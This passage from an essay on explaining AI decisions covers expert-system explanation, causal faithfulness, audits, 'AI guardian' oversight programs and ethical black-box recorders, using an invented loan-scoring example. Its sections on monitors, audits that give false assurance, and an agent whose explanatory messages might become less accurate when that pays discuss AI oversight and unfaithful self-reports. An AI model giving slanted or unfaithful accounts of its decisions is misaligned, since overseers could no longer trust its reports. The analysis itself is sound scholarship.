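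A gentler alternative is to raise the pattern between cases. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) distinguishes preparatory help, given before a person considers a particular case, from help given on the spot while the person is deliberating. Preparatory help also influences later decisions, but no more than a training course would.

Explanations during a decision suit people who work alongside a machine and may need to step in. The Frogger rationales were meant for this, and speed was one of their main attractions. But explaining during a decision leaves little time to test anything. AXIS has to run several simulations and consult a language model after each, so it is too slow to be much use to a passenger during a lane change, though it can explain the manoeuvre the next day.

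For loans, it seems best to collect the evidence during the decision and explain the decision afterwards. The applicant can wait a day for a tested explanation, but the evidence may be gone by then. A model's activations are lost unless somebody stores them or can rerun exactly the same model on the same input. A loan officer may have forgotten his reasons by the time an applicant complains, whereas the Frogger players gave theirs within seconds of each move. An event recorder could save the evidence for a separate explainer to use later.

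### A report or a conversation

An explainer can issue a fixed report or answer questions. Conversation lets the listener say which comparison she has in mind. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, tried a conversational explainer with 77 people. Participants saw Artemis, a simulation in which cartoon cats learn over many generations to dodge falling hot dogs. Beside it on the screen was Pythia, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that could draw on Artemis's source code and settings. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes to work out what was happening, and could adjust four sliders.

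Many participants reached other conclusions about how the simulation worked. Two decided that the reset button locked in their chosen slider values, and built a careful experimental routine around it, but the button returned the sliders to their defaults and restarted the simulation. In several sessions, people moved the mouse or pressed the arrow keys to instruct the cats, and concluded that this trained them. When a married couple asked Pythia who it wanted to win, it replied that it had no preferences but mentioned that an AI controlled the cats. The wife concluded that the AI was playing for the cats.

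Pythia had the information to correct the mistake about the reset button, but it replied only to typed questions, and each reply took 10 to 30 seconds. Meanwhile the cats kept moving, so people looked at them instead. Klowait and colleagues conclude that a chatbot becomes an explainer only when its users treat it as one. They analysed recordings of what people said and did, but did not measure whether Pythia improved anyone's understanding.

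The woman refused a loan would be in a worse position than the couple, because she has no sliders to try. If the officer has told her that debts were the problem, she may spend the whole conversation asking how quickly to repay them. A chatbot that only answers her questions could answer them all truthfully and never mention the postcode. So the explainer should begin with a short report of what the decision was based on, then take questions.

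### Whom it serves

An explainer that has found every cause of a decision still has to choose which ones to mention and to whom. The toy scoring model refused the woman because of both her income and her postcode. An explainer working for the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan on a salary of £36,500, but leave out her postcode, which is the cause she could complain about.

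An explainer working for the applicant would begin with the postcode and warn her not to count on clearing her debts. One working for a regulator might hardly mention her. It would count the applicants who would have narrowly qualified without the 15-point deduction and report where they lived. It might also disclose the full points system, which the lender would rather keep from applicants in case they tailored their answers to it. All three explainers could be perfectly faithful, so a test of faithfulness would not distinguish between them.

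There is more to hide in the officer's case. Suppose his Companion knows about the borrower who defaulted three years ago and about the officer's fear of his manager. If it served only him, it would discuss both with him in private and tell the applicant nothing. If it served the applicant, it would tell her how her postcode affected the decision. It could leave out the officer's fear, since she can do little with that information, and it should not identify the earlier borrower. A regulator would want to know whether other officers avoided the same district and whether managers had encouraged them to. The lender might want everything, including grounds for dismissing the officer, so "the decision-maker" can mean two parties, the officer and the lender, with opposed interests.

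Wilks's Companion would struggle to serve both the officer and the applicants. It learns from what the officer confesses, and he would soon stop confessing if it reported to the people he had turned down. But applicants have little reason to trust a program that keeps the officer's secrets. Two programs would work better than one. The officer could keep his Companion, and applicants could have a second explainer that saw only the files and the decisions. It might miss the old default, but it could detect that the postcode mattered, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

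### Explaining a choice or questioning it

An AI system can also help with a person's choice without explaining it. O'Neill and colleagues discuss artificial ethics assistants, which they define as AI systems for improving human moral thinking. They focus on people who want to live up to their own values. Their example is Flora, who doesn't know what to order for lunch after her friends have argued about meat and the climate. An assistant might tell her which dish took the most resources to produce. When her grandmother has cooked a chicken, it might remind her that she has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings in the past. The function that O'Neill and colleagues call the "moral psychologist" is closest to Wilks's explainer, because it looks for the principles behind a person's judgements.

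Other designs mostly ask questions. Lara and Deckers's "Socratic Assistant", as O'Neill and colleagues describe it, would deliberate with users and test whether their beliefs are factually, logically and ethically sound. Savulescu and Maslen imagined a program that asks, among other things, whether the user expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. Tim Miller, who wrote the survey of explanation, also proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against a hypothesis the person already has.

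Suppose the officer hypothesizes that the woman's debts make her a bad risk. An evaluative program would give the evidence for this, but also show that he lent to someone across the river with the same income and debts. It wouldn't have to infer his motives, so it couldn't get them wrong. He would have to work out for himself why he treated the two applicants differently, and he might notice that their postcodes differ.

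He might equally come up with a better excuse. Whatever he learned, the woman would still have no explanation of why he refused her. Questioning works best before a decision and for the person making it, so it can't replace an explainer for the person affected by the decision. It is also meant to change the decision.

O'Neill and colleagues raise three problems for ethics assistants: they need sensitive data about their users' morals, outsiders influence the assistants in ways users cannot trace, and users may take their advice without having adequate reasons. All three apply to explainers, though not equally.

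The problem of moral data is worse for a Companion than for a lunch adviser. O'Neill and colleagues say that employers, spouses, landlords, governments and loan providers, among others, would like to see a record of somebody's values and past conduct. Such records could also support guesses about people who never used an assistant. They accept that engineering, law and new social norms might reduce some of the risks, but remain wary of highly personalized assistants until that happens. An explainer that sees only files and decisions avoids much of the problem because it doesn't collect what people confess about themselves, although an officer's decisions can still be revealing.

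The people who design an assistant can influence its users, because they decide what it asks about and in what order it presents the options. The order alone can affect how people reason. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that being able to ignore the advice or switch the assistant off is enough to keep users in control, because users would probably be unable to tell whether the advice served their own values or somebody else's. A causal explanation is easier to check than moral advice. If the explanation is that the postcode decided a case, someone can change the postcode and rerun the scoring model, whoever designed the explainer, but users cannot so easily check what the designer chose to leave out.

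Some philosophers hold that an action has moral worth only if the person understands why it is right. If Flora eats her grandmother's chicken solely because a program told her to, she may have done the right thing without acting morally, and she will be no better able to judge for herself next time. This objection can also apply to an explainer, even though it supplies reasons, because an officer who believes he is biased only because his Companion told him so is in much the same position as Flora. O'Neill and colleagues say that the problem would ease if the assistant helped its user to acquire reasons of their own, though they suspect that the workings of such systems may be too complex for that. This is easier for the Companion, which can put the two applicants' files side by side so that the officer can compare them himself.

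Dependence would remain a risk. O'Neill and colleagues worry that people could lose moral skills they no longer practise, and that someone who keeps hearing about their own inconsistencies might lower their standards to get some peace. They think preparatory help is less likely to cause deskilling, because it is meant to leave people with abilities they can use alone. An officer whose Companion accounts for every refusal might stop asking himself why he refuses people. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, and O'Neill and colleagues want good evidence against it before anyone releases such a system.

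### The options compared

Some of the examples in this table are working systems, and others are proposals or belong to the invented lender.

| Choice | Option | Example | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Behaviour only | Frogger rationales | Fast, and needs no view of the decision process | May give reasons the decision-maker never had |
| Access | Behaviour and a simulator | AXIS | Can test whether a factor changed the decision | Needs something to rerun, and misses causes it never tests |
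| Access | Internal activations | Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders | Can reveal what a model withholds | Often wrong, and cannot show alone what affected the outcome |
| Timing | Before the decision | Ethics assistants (proposed) | May prevent a bad decision | Gives the explainer a part in the decision |
| Timing | During the decision | Frogger rationales | Lets people step in | Leaves little time for tests |
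| Timing | After the decision | AXIS | Leaves time for tests | Comes too late to prevent harm, and evidence may be gone |
| Form | Fixed report | Letter to the applicant (invented) | Can volunteer what she would not ask about | Cannot answer her next question |
| Form | Dialogue | Pythia | Can answer the user's own question | May leave false beliefs alone if nobody asks |
| Loyalty | Decision-maker | Wilks's Companion (proposed) | Hears confidences | May omit causes that others could contest |
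| Loyalty | Person affected | Applicant's explainer (invented) | Names what she can change or contest | Hears no confidences from the officer |
| Loyalty | Third party | Regulator's explainer (invented) | Finds patterns across many cases | May tell the applicant nothing |
| Help for a human decision-maker | Explaining the choice | Wilks's Companion (proposed) | Can reveal a cause the person had missed | Misleads if it names the wrong cause |
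| Help for a human decision-maker | Questioning the choice | Socratic Assistant, evaluative AI (proposed) | Needs no theory of the person's motives | Gives the people affected no account |

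## The case for building explanation into the decision-maker

If a lender's scoring model produced its own explanations, the lender would not need a separate explainer. People who favour this design argue that an explanation deserves trust only if it comes from the decision-maker, and that an outsider's explanation is a guess. The dispute is older than today's machine learning and began with expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules.

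### Why a trace was not enough

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, could answer the questions "how" and "why". Gilbert describes its answers as an easy by-product of how it worked. It reasoned backwards from a goal to the facts that would settle it, so at any moment it had a list of unfinished goals. If a doctor asked why it had requested a fact, it could print the goal that depended on that fact.

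An explanation of this kind is a trace, a record of the program's own steps, so its faithfulness is hard to dispute. Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that it was still a poor explanation for a doctor. He had worked on the Digitalis Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that steadies the heartbeat. A helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions such as too much calcium in the blood.

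The program could translate its own code into English. For calcium, it printed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added hypercalcaemia to the reasons for reduction. The explanation included adding an item to a list because that step was in the code, though no doctor would count such bookkeeping as part of the treatment. No line mentioned why calcium mattered.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing digitalis. He replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program couldn't have given this reason, because a programmer had used the medical knowledge to write the code but hadn't included it in the program. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe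 includes baking powder.

The programmer could have stored ready-made answers, but then anyone could change the code without changing the text, and the two might no longer match.

### XPLAIN

Swartout's solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the Digitalis Advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from the abstract goal of administering digitalis and broke it into more specific goals until it reached basic operations such as adding two numbers.

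XPLAIN drew on a store of medical facts about what causes what and a store of principles about what to do. One principle was that if a finding in a patient can cause a danger that too much of the drug also causes, the program should check for that finding and lower the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched the facts for findings that fitted this principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, either of which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat that digitalis can also cause, so it wrote a check for each.

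When the finished program requested a patient's potassium level, the doctor could type "why?" instead of entering it. XPLAIN then went back from that step to the principle behind it, filled in the facts and printed an explanation that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart prone to the same disturbance, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor typed "why?" again when the program requested the calcium level, the answer was shorter and pointed out the parallel with potassium.

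Swartout called these answers justifications, and they do give reasons why the dose is right, but they also identify causes of the program's behavior. If the store of facts had contained no link between calcium and fibrillation, XPLAIN would not have written the calcium check. XPLAIN used the medical knowledge when it wrote the code, and the program doesn't use it again when a patient arrives.

The same method would give an applicant information that the toy scoring model's arithmetic leaves out. The sum shows that she lost 15 points for her postcode, but not why anyone chose 15 or how her district got onto the list. A design record could show whether the list came from a study of past defaults or from a manager's hunch.

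Swartout at first thought it was too hard to get a program to write another one, which is the obvious objection to this approach, and he planned to build the design records by hand. He came to suspect that explanation and automatic programming shared the same main difficulty, representing the knowledge, and that solving it for explanation would make automatic programming much easier. He left this as a conjecture, and his evidence was one medical program with three sensitivity factors.

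### The fidelity requirement

Moore and Paris (1991), who worked on the Explainable Expert System (EES), the successor to XPLAIN, made this a requirement. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* lists nine requirements, the first of which is fidelity. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, and to ensure this the system must compose its text directly from the knowledge sources it used to solve the problem. Most of the other requirements concern the audience, such as answering follow-up questions and putting the same point another way.

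In one example, a program advises people on their code in Lisp, a programming language, and recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Its knowledge base lists many differences between the two, and the program selects the one that affects how easy the code will be to maintain, which is that SETF works on a wider class of variables. Its record of the user shows that she doesn't know the name of this class, so the program adds a definition.

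The explanation sounds natural and uses genuine material, but the program built it to persuade the user to make the change. Moore and Paris's definition of fidelity covers where the material comes from, but not which parts of it the program selects.

A worse gap is that an explainer can use the same knowledge as the decision-maker without describing the steps that led to the decision. Suppose the lender uses an expert system with one rule about debts and another about postcodes, and the applicant was rejected because of the postcode rule. An explanation based on the debts rule would draw on the right knowledge base but still be false. Moore and Paris say that an explainable system must keep a history of what it did, and an explainer that used this history would catch the mistake. Another group of researchers chose to rely on such a history much less.

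### Explanation as a second problem

In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson treated explaining a conclusion as a complex problem in its own right. They thought traces were far better suited to the engineers who maintained a system than to the people who used it, and they repeated this complaint in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information the system never used.

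Their program, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the expert system reached a conclusion, Rex used a separate store of knowledge about the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. The design allowed the explanation to follow the expert system's trace closely for an engineer and more loosely for an ordinary user. Miller also allowed that a system might have a model used only for explanation.

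Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, thought that human experts do much the same. They forget many of the details of how they solved a problem, so they explain it by combining what they remember with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He suggested that this freedom might partly explain why human explanations are so good. He added that the explainer could substitute an easier strategy if the expert system's own was too complicated for a user. Researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over whether explanation should rank as a task equal to solving the problem, but Wick reported that most participants in 1993 supported the idea.

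The comparison with human experts supports arguments both for and against building explanation into the decision-maker. A loan officer who fills the gaps in his memory from the lending handbook will tell the applicant that her debts are too high, which may not have been his actual reason. The process that makes expert explanations fluent could equally produce confabulations.

If an explainer of this kind receives only the data and the conclusion, it gets identical inputs from two officers who refuse the same woman for different reasons. It must therefore give the same account of both decisions, and that account will be false for at least one of them.

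### Does it deceive the user?

In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) raised this question about their own program, which explains plans for a lathe (a machine that shapes metal by rotating it against a cutting tool). Their program never uses the trace of the program that made the plan.

If a user asks why the plan calls for a size 15 cutting insert, the explainer looks for rules about insert size that apply to the job and agree with the plan, and chooses the most specific. In the published session, it found a rule that cuts with a medium chip section need a square insert of size 15. When the user asked where the rule came from, the explainer gave the title of a textbook on lathing. It would have given the same answers if a person had written the plan.

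Kühn and Birk accept that engineers need a trace to check that a system works correctly, but argue that most end users want to know whether the plan is good. They compare three solutions: the one that works best in practice, the one the planning program proposes, and the one with the best arguments behind it. For users, it matters how far the second and third are from the first, not how far they are from each other. The explainer can also criticize a plan by reporting that it cannot justify the chosen insert size when every relevant rule recommends a different one.

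That is a good defence for someone running a lathe, who can reject the plan and mainly needs the part to come out right, but the applicant can't reject the refusal. Given the lender's handbook and her file, an explainer of this design would find a rule against lending to people with heavy debts and modest incomes, confirm that the rule applied to her and was consistent with the refusal, and print it with a page number. It would do the same if the officer had refused her because of her postcode, which no handbook mentions, so the rule it cited would not be his real reason.

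Wick's own terms help to locate the mistake. He separates world explanations, which describe how something such as a heart works, from decision explanations, which describe the steps in solving a problem. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, similarly distinguishes explanation as problem-solving from the explanation of a reasoning process. When the user asks about the plan, the lathe program gives a world explanation, which is usually what the user needs for metalwork, but the applicant needs a decision explanation.

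### A record made during the reasoning

In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues criticized both designs. EES made developers write out abstract knowledge that the system didn't need for reasoning, and few were eager to do it. The researchers thought it was hard for one person to be an expert both in a subject and in communicating it. They also noted that a popular textbook on expert systems stressed the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but didn't mention it in the remaining 600 pages. Rex spared developers the extra work, but it repeated much of the reasoning the expert system had already done.

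Both complaints are about labour rather than whether the explanations were true, but the alternative that Barzilay and colleagues built does affect their truth. Their Security Assistant recommends protections for computer systems. While it reasons, it fills in a second record, which someone else designed for explanation, and a text generator then writes the explanation from that record. In one example it recommends security measures at a site because they prevent illegal logins, which could let an intruder modify and then substitute a data file.

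The system fills in the record as it goes, so nobody has to guess afterwards how it reached its conclusion. But the record can hold only what its designer provided for. When the Security Assistant determines whether a defence prevents some damage, it considers five things, including where the defence is and what would cancel it. The record keeps only the defence and the damage. It also cannot store the relation that links an asset and a location to a likely method of attack.

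These omissions probably make the text easier to read. But a lender could use the same design with boxes for income and debts and none for postcode. Every letter would then come from a record made during the decision, but none would mention postcode, the cause that an applicant could contest.

### Rudin's argument

A model that learns from data may contain no hand-written knowledge for an explainer to use. One common remedy is to train a simpler model to imitate the black box (a model whose workings people can't follow) and offer the simpler model as the explanation. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

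She argues that if the second model agrees with the black box in every case, the lender can use that model to make the decisions and throw the black box away, and that if it doesn't always agree, it is wrong about what the black box does for some applicants.

Suppose an explainer summarizes the toy scoring model in one rule: applicants from the listed districts get a loan if they earn at least £40,000, and otherwise they don't. The rule is correct for the woman who was refused and for her neighbour who earns £40,000. But someone in the district with no debts and an income of £32,000 scores 49 and gets the loan, while someone who earns £40,000 and owes £25,000 scores 40 and doesn't. The explainer could add exceptions for these two and then for other people, but by the time it had covered everyone, it would have reconstructed the scoring model.

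The dilemma rules out any explainer that offers a simple substitute for the whole model, but not one that explains a single case by running the model itself. By testing one altered application, such an explainer can establish that "You would have got the loan at an address across the river" is exactly true of this applicant, without predicting what happens to anyone else. But it must do this again for the next applicant. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) makes this criticism of methods that aim explicitly for faithfulness, describing them as local in scope and resource-intensive to scale.

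Another reply is that the lender may have no interpretable model good enough to replace the black box. Roy and colleagues group Rudin's article with work that forces a network's intermediate steps into a form people can read. They grant that such steps are faithful by design but object that engineers must alter the system itself, that the method needs enough data or subject knowledge, and that the representations best for performance often conflict with those best for explanation.

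The strength of this objection depends on the task. Income, debts and postcode already mean something to people, so a readable points system may lose little accuracy, and a lender who claims otherwise should have to show the difference in defaults. A large language model that reads covering letters is a much harder case, because a letter isn't a short list of features that someone could assign points to, and turning it into one would probably take another model that nobody could read. So Rudin's advice is most persuasive for decisions like the toy model's, and much less persuasive for the systems whose opacity worries people most.

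### An agent that uses its own messages

Roy and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a way to build explanation into a network without making the whole network readable. Their agent was a program that moved around a simulated building and carried a memory from one moment to the next. Engineers often attach a small network called a decoder to such a memory to translate it into something readable, such as which room contains a certain object.

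As with a language model's activations, finding information in the agent's memory does not show that the agent uses it. An agent might store the fact that an object is in the blue room and still enter that room only because it always turns left. Roy and colleagues therefore wanted causal faithfulness, meaning that if someone replaces the message with a different one, the agent should behave as the new message implies. An attached decoder can't meet this standard because its output doesn't go back into the agent, so changing the message has no effect on what the agent does.

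The simplest fix, feeding the message back into the agent, barely helps. The agent then computes its next memory from the message as well as from its current memory and what it observes, but the message only repeats what the memory already contains, so the agent gains nothing by learning to use it.

During training, Causal Self-Talk replaces the agent's current memory with one from earlier in the episode but keeps the current message. The agent then has to rely on the message for whatever the older memory lacks.

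| Design | Next memory comes from | Effect of planting a different message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | Observation and current memory | None is possible |
| Re-routed decoder | Observation, message and current memory | Slightly above chance |
| Causal Self-Talk | Observation, message and, at times in training, an earlier memory | Much larger |

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use the message. One rewarded it for doing its task well after losing its memory. Another trained it to behave as it would have with its memory intact, and the third trained it to rebuild the missing memory.

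The building had five rooms, with a duck in each of the four outer ones. Every duck carried one of four invented names, such as "dax" or "plork", which the agent could read only by entering the room. An instruction told the agent which duck to collect. It then returned to the middle room for another instruction, and one time in ten the names moved to different ducks. To do well, the agent had to remember which duck was where, and its message gave the locations in readable form.

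To test causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues planted a message placing the wanted duck in a random room and recorded whether the agent went there next. When the messages had a fixed format covering all four ducks, every version of Causal Self-Talk did far better than the decoders. Results were weaker when the messages were sentences about one duck. Training by reward still worked best, training to match behaviour had a moderate effect, and training to rebuild the memory either disrupted the agent's learning or achieved little. In the fixed format, all the agents were about equally good at collecting ducks, so the explanations apparently did not reduce performance.

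Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode to make a planted message effective, so their test shows only that the agent acts on the message when it has little else to go on. In ordinary operation, the agent's memory and message contain much the same information, and the experiment doesn't show which of them influences its actions. They suggest that resetting the memory to a more recent point would help, because the agent would then have to combine the message with what it still remembered.

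They also warn that training by reward may have succeeded because, in this task, an accurate message was also the most useful one. A lender's model might earn more with a less accurate message. The messages described only where the ducks were, but a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals and plans.

### A companion on the outside

A separate explainer cannot be causally faithful in this sense, because changing its report doesn't change the decision. But a report can be accurate without affecting what it describes. For example, a speedometer can show a car's speed correctly even though moving its needle doesn't change that speed.

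A speedometer's reading is right because it would have been different if the car had been going at another speed. An outside explainer can meet the same condition if it would have given a different account had the applicant been refused for a different reason. The lathe program doesn't meet it, because it finds the same rule whatever the planner did. An explainer that reruns the scoring model with a new postcode does, at least for the features it changes. So the case for built-in explanation succeeds against outside explainers that see only the file and the outcome, but it is much weaker against one that can test the decision-maker.

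The demand for built-in explanation is of little help with the loan officer. Nobody kept a design record while he learned his job, and following Rudin's advice would mean letting a points system make his decisions. The lender could, however, imitate Causal Self-Talk with two people. One officer would read the application and write a note, and a colleague who saw only the note would decide. The first officer could still slant the note, and the lender would have to pay them both. But the colleague could not refuse anyone because of a postcode that the note left out, and the applicant could ask to see the note.

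## The case for auditing decisions instead of explaining them

Unlike a separate explainer or a built-in explanation, an audit doesn't require anybody to find out why a decision-maker decided as it did. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that when machines make the decisions, other machines will have to help check them.

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, imagine a lawsuit against a bank that has refused loans to a disproportionate number of African American applicants. The bank's officials reply that an AI program has made the loan decisions for three years, and that they ruled out any use of race or a proxy for it, such as zip code, when they chose the program. The applicants then show the court that the program refused African Americans with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it approved.

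This proves discrimination, but the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly, so the court also needs to know whether anyone intended it. The bank might have told the programmers to use race after all, or the program might have found in its data that race was an efficient substitute for class, education and geography. The Etzionis thought no human expert could tell which had happened by reading the program, so the court would need another program to examine it.

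### AI guardians

The Etzionis call such programs AI guardians. They would divide AI into operational programs, which make decisions, and oversight programs, which keep those decisions within bounds. One reason for oversight is that operational programs keep learning after release, so a self-driving car that has been tested once may later behave differently. Guardians would also need far less time and money than human inspectors. The Etzionis expected them to respect privacy better because a program has no interests of its own, although the people who pay for it do.

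*Keeping AI Legal* and a companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, in Communications of the ACM, describe several kinds:

| Guardian | What it does | Example | Reports or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out how a harm came about and whether anyone intended it | Investigates a series of drone crashes | Reports |
| Auditor | Checks results for bias or self-interest | Checks whether financial software recommends investments that benefit its developers | Reports |
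| Inspector | Reviews security programs | Follows up unauthorized access to information | Mainly reports |
| Monitor | Accompanies a machine as it learns | Keeps a self-driving car from learning to speed | Intervenes |
| Enforcer | Acts when someone ignores a warning | Suspends the clearance of a military contractor that hackers keep breaking into | Intervenes |
| Ethics bot | Works out its owner's values and guides the owner's machines by them | Tells a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies | Intervenes |

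Only guardians that report, rather than intervene, stay separate from the decision, though the Etzionis do not sort them this way. A monitor that stops a car from copying other drivers' speeding helps decide how fast the car goes, as Michie's wrapper would have. An enforcer at the lender might reverse every refusal that depended on a postcode, and people could then demand explanations of the enforcer's decisions too. An ethics bot learns its owner's values from past behaviour, much as Wilks's Companion would, and then uses them to influence new choices.

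An interrogator does more than audit a decision, though it does not change it. In one of the Etzionis' examples, a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan. The interrogator has to find out whether the program used an illegally obtained medical record or inferred the illness from purchases of a wig, vitamins and a lot of soap, an inference the Etzionis say was legal. Because it has to find out what caused the decision, an interrogator is a separate explainer. The Etzionis do not say how it would do this.

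### Asking the system about invented people

Etzioni and Li's 2019 Wired article, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, proposes a simpler approach called "auditable AI", meaning systems that outsiders can test with hypothetical cases. An auditor changes a defendant's gender or a loan applicant's neighbourhood and compares the outputs.

Etzioni and Li thought that accurate automatic explanations of most AI decisions were not yet possible. A neural network may combine thousands of inputs, each shifting the result slightly, so an explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of them. Even an accurate finding can mislead. Etzioni and Li mention researchers who found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because they received immediate care.

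To audit the toy scoring model, an outsider would invent applicants, submit each one twice with only the postcode changed, and record the outcomes. The auditor would not see the scores, but they show why the pairs turn out differently:

| Invented applicant | Across the river | In the listed district | Does the postcode change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £30,000, owes £12,000 | 48, approval | 33, refusal | Yes |
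| Earns £40,000, owes £12,000 | 68, approval | 53, approval | No |
| Earns £25,000, owes £10,000 | 40, refusal | 25, refusal | No |

Only the first pair exposes the postcode rule. The 15-point deduction changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise score at least 46 but less than 61, so the auditor needs many applicants in that range. A program can easily submit thousands. But an audit that tested only people earning £40,000 with debts of up to £19,000 would find nothing wrong, and the lender could advertise the result. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that poor audits give this kind of false assurance and can even excuse the harm they were supposed to prevent.

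Etzioni and Li claim that audits have two main advantages over explanations. A neutral third party is a better check on bias than an explanation controlled by the system's maker, and companies should resist audits less because they don't have to reveal trade secrets. A separate explainer run by a neutral party would share the first advantage, which comes from the auditor's independence. The second is weaker for simple systems. A patient auditor could work out from approvals and refusals alone that, in the toy model, £1,000 of debt cancels £500 of income and a listed postcode cancels £7,500. Etzioni and Li themselves imagine guardians that use audit results to build outside models of a system.

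Audits are most useful for finding patterns across decisions. *Communications of the ACM* notes that some problems may emerge only in aggregate. If the loan officer refuses half the applicants from one district and a third of similar applicants from another, each refusal could look normal on its own, but an auditor could find the pattern by comparing his old files.

The Etzionis warn that smart programs make even minor offences easy to detect, and they think free societies do not really want full enforcement of every law. This is one reason a search warrant must say what the police are looking for. An auditor with the officer's whole career on file could probably find something to hold against him, whatever it had set out to check.

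### What the woman would learn

Suppose the audit finds that changing the postcode reversed 120 of 1,000 decisions. The woman who earns £30,000 reads the report and correctly blames her postcode. A neighbour who earns £25,000 and owes £10,000 reads the same report and blames hers, but the lender would have refused her at any address. The audit shows that the lender broke its policy, but it doesn't show either woman why she was refused.

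The auditor could find out by resubmitting each woman's own application with only the postcode changed. A separate explainer would run the same test, so the two methods differ less in their tools than in what people do with the results. Etzioni and Li say that auditing complements explanation and can help confirm or refute an explanation. They also accept that a patient will want an accurate, understandable explanation of a cancer diagnosis and not just an audit.

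Changing one feature of an application can also miss discrimination. The bank in the Etzionis' lawsuit had ruled out using zip codes. If its program never received them, changing the zip code on an application could not change the outcome, but the program might have learned to use something else that varies by neighbourhood, such as where applicants shop. The plaintiffs uncovered the discrimination by comparing real applicants with similar credit scores. A good audit would therefore compare real applicants as well as change individual features.

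Neither method would show whether anyone intended the 15-point deduction. Suppose a programmer typed it into one scoring model, and another model learned it from old defaults. Both models would score every hypothetical application identically, so the court would need records of how each was developed to tell them apart.

### The ethical black box

Records are also the main source of evidence after accidents. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Its purpose is to let people see what happened inside a machine, unlike the black box that Rudin objected to.

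*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft standard for what the box should store in robots that interact with people. The stored data includes what the robot sensed, how it moved and what it decided, with the date and time. In the sample record, a wheeled robot logs its battery level, wheel angles and infrared sensor readings, then a code for turning left and the reason "obstacle detected". By default, the box might record movements every two seconds and a camera image every ten.

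Once the box is full, it overwrites its oldest records. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. A crash makes it obvious that the records need checking, but a loan applicant might not suspect anything for months, so a lender's box would have to keep its records much longer.

Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues hope the records could also help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note a robot reading its own box would break the one-way rule. A separate explainer could read the box and answer without breaking the rule.

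*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes who should read the records after an accident. The team has an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the accident site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. They use why-because analysis, which links each event to its causes in a diagram, and can check any link with a counterfactual test.

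In their fictional worked example, an elderly woman called Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The box shows that the robot had kept losing its connection to the hub for her home's sensors, and that its own sensors were producing faulty data. It had also repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand. Only by interviewing a cleaner do the investigators learn that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, but that the lost connection and damaged sensors prevented it from raising the alarm.

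Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) later tried the method on a warehouse accident acted out by volunteers, which they describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the script, a man named Paul, wearing a powered suit for lifting boxes, scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later a box falls on Paul. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed everyone and read the suit's records.

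The investigators correctly inferred that the suit had lost power during Paul's accident, because every reading had dropped to zero. The organizers had cut the power on purpose. But zeros could also mean that the box itself had failed, so Winfield and colleagues recommend adding a regular signal to show that the robot is working. The investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The records showed no arm movement by the suit, but a fault that day had kept the box from recording the muscle sensors. The investigators found the data hard to interpret and warned that logs can mislead because they record only part of what happened.

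*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the stronger claim that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made the wrong decision. This might be true of a robot that works through explicit rules. More often, a record shows what came before a decision without showing which parts of it mattered. The toy model's record for the woman would read +60, −12, −15, 33, refusal. It wouldn't show that her debts made no difference. To find that out, someone would have to remove them and redo the sum.

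The draft standard also makes the reason for a decision optional. If the robot's software supplies one, the box stores it whether or not it is true. A lending program that logged "debts too high" would only have recorded its own explanation and the time. The record is still very useful to an explainer, because it preserves the exact application and outcome the explainer needs for its tests.

### Who will guard the guardians?

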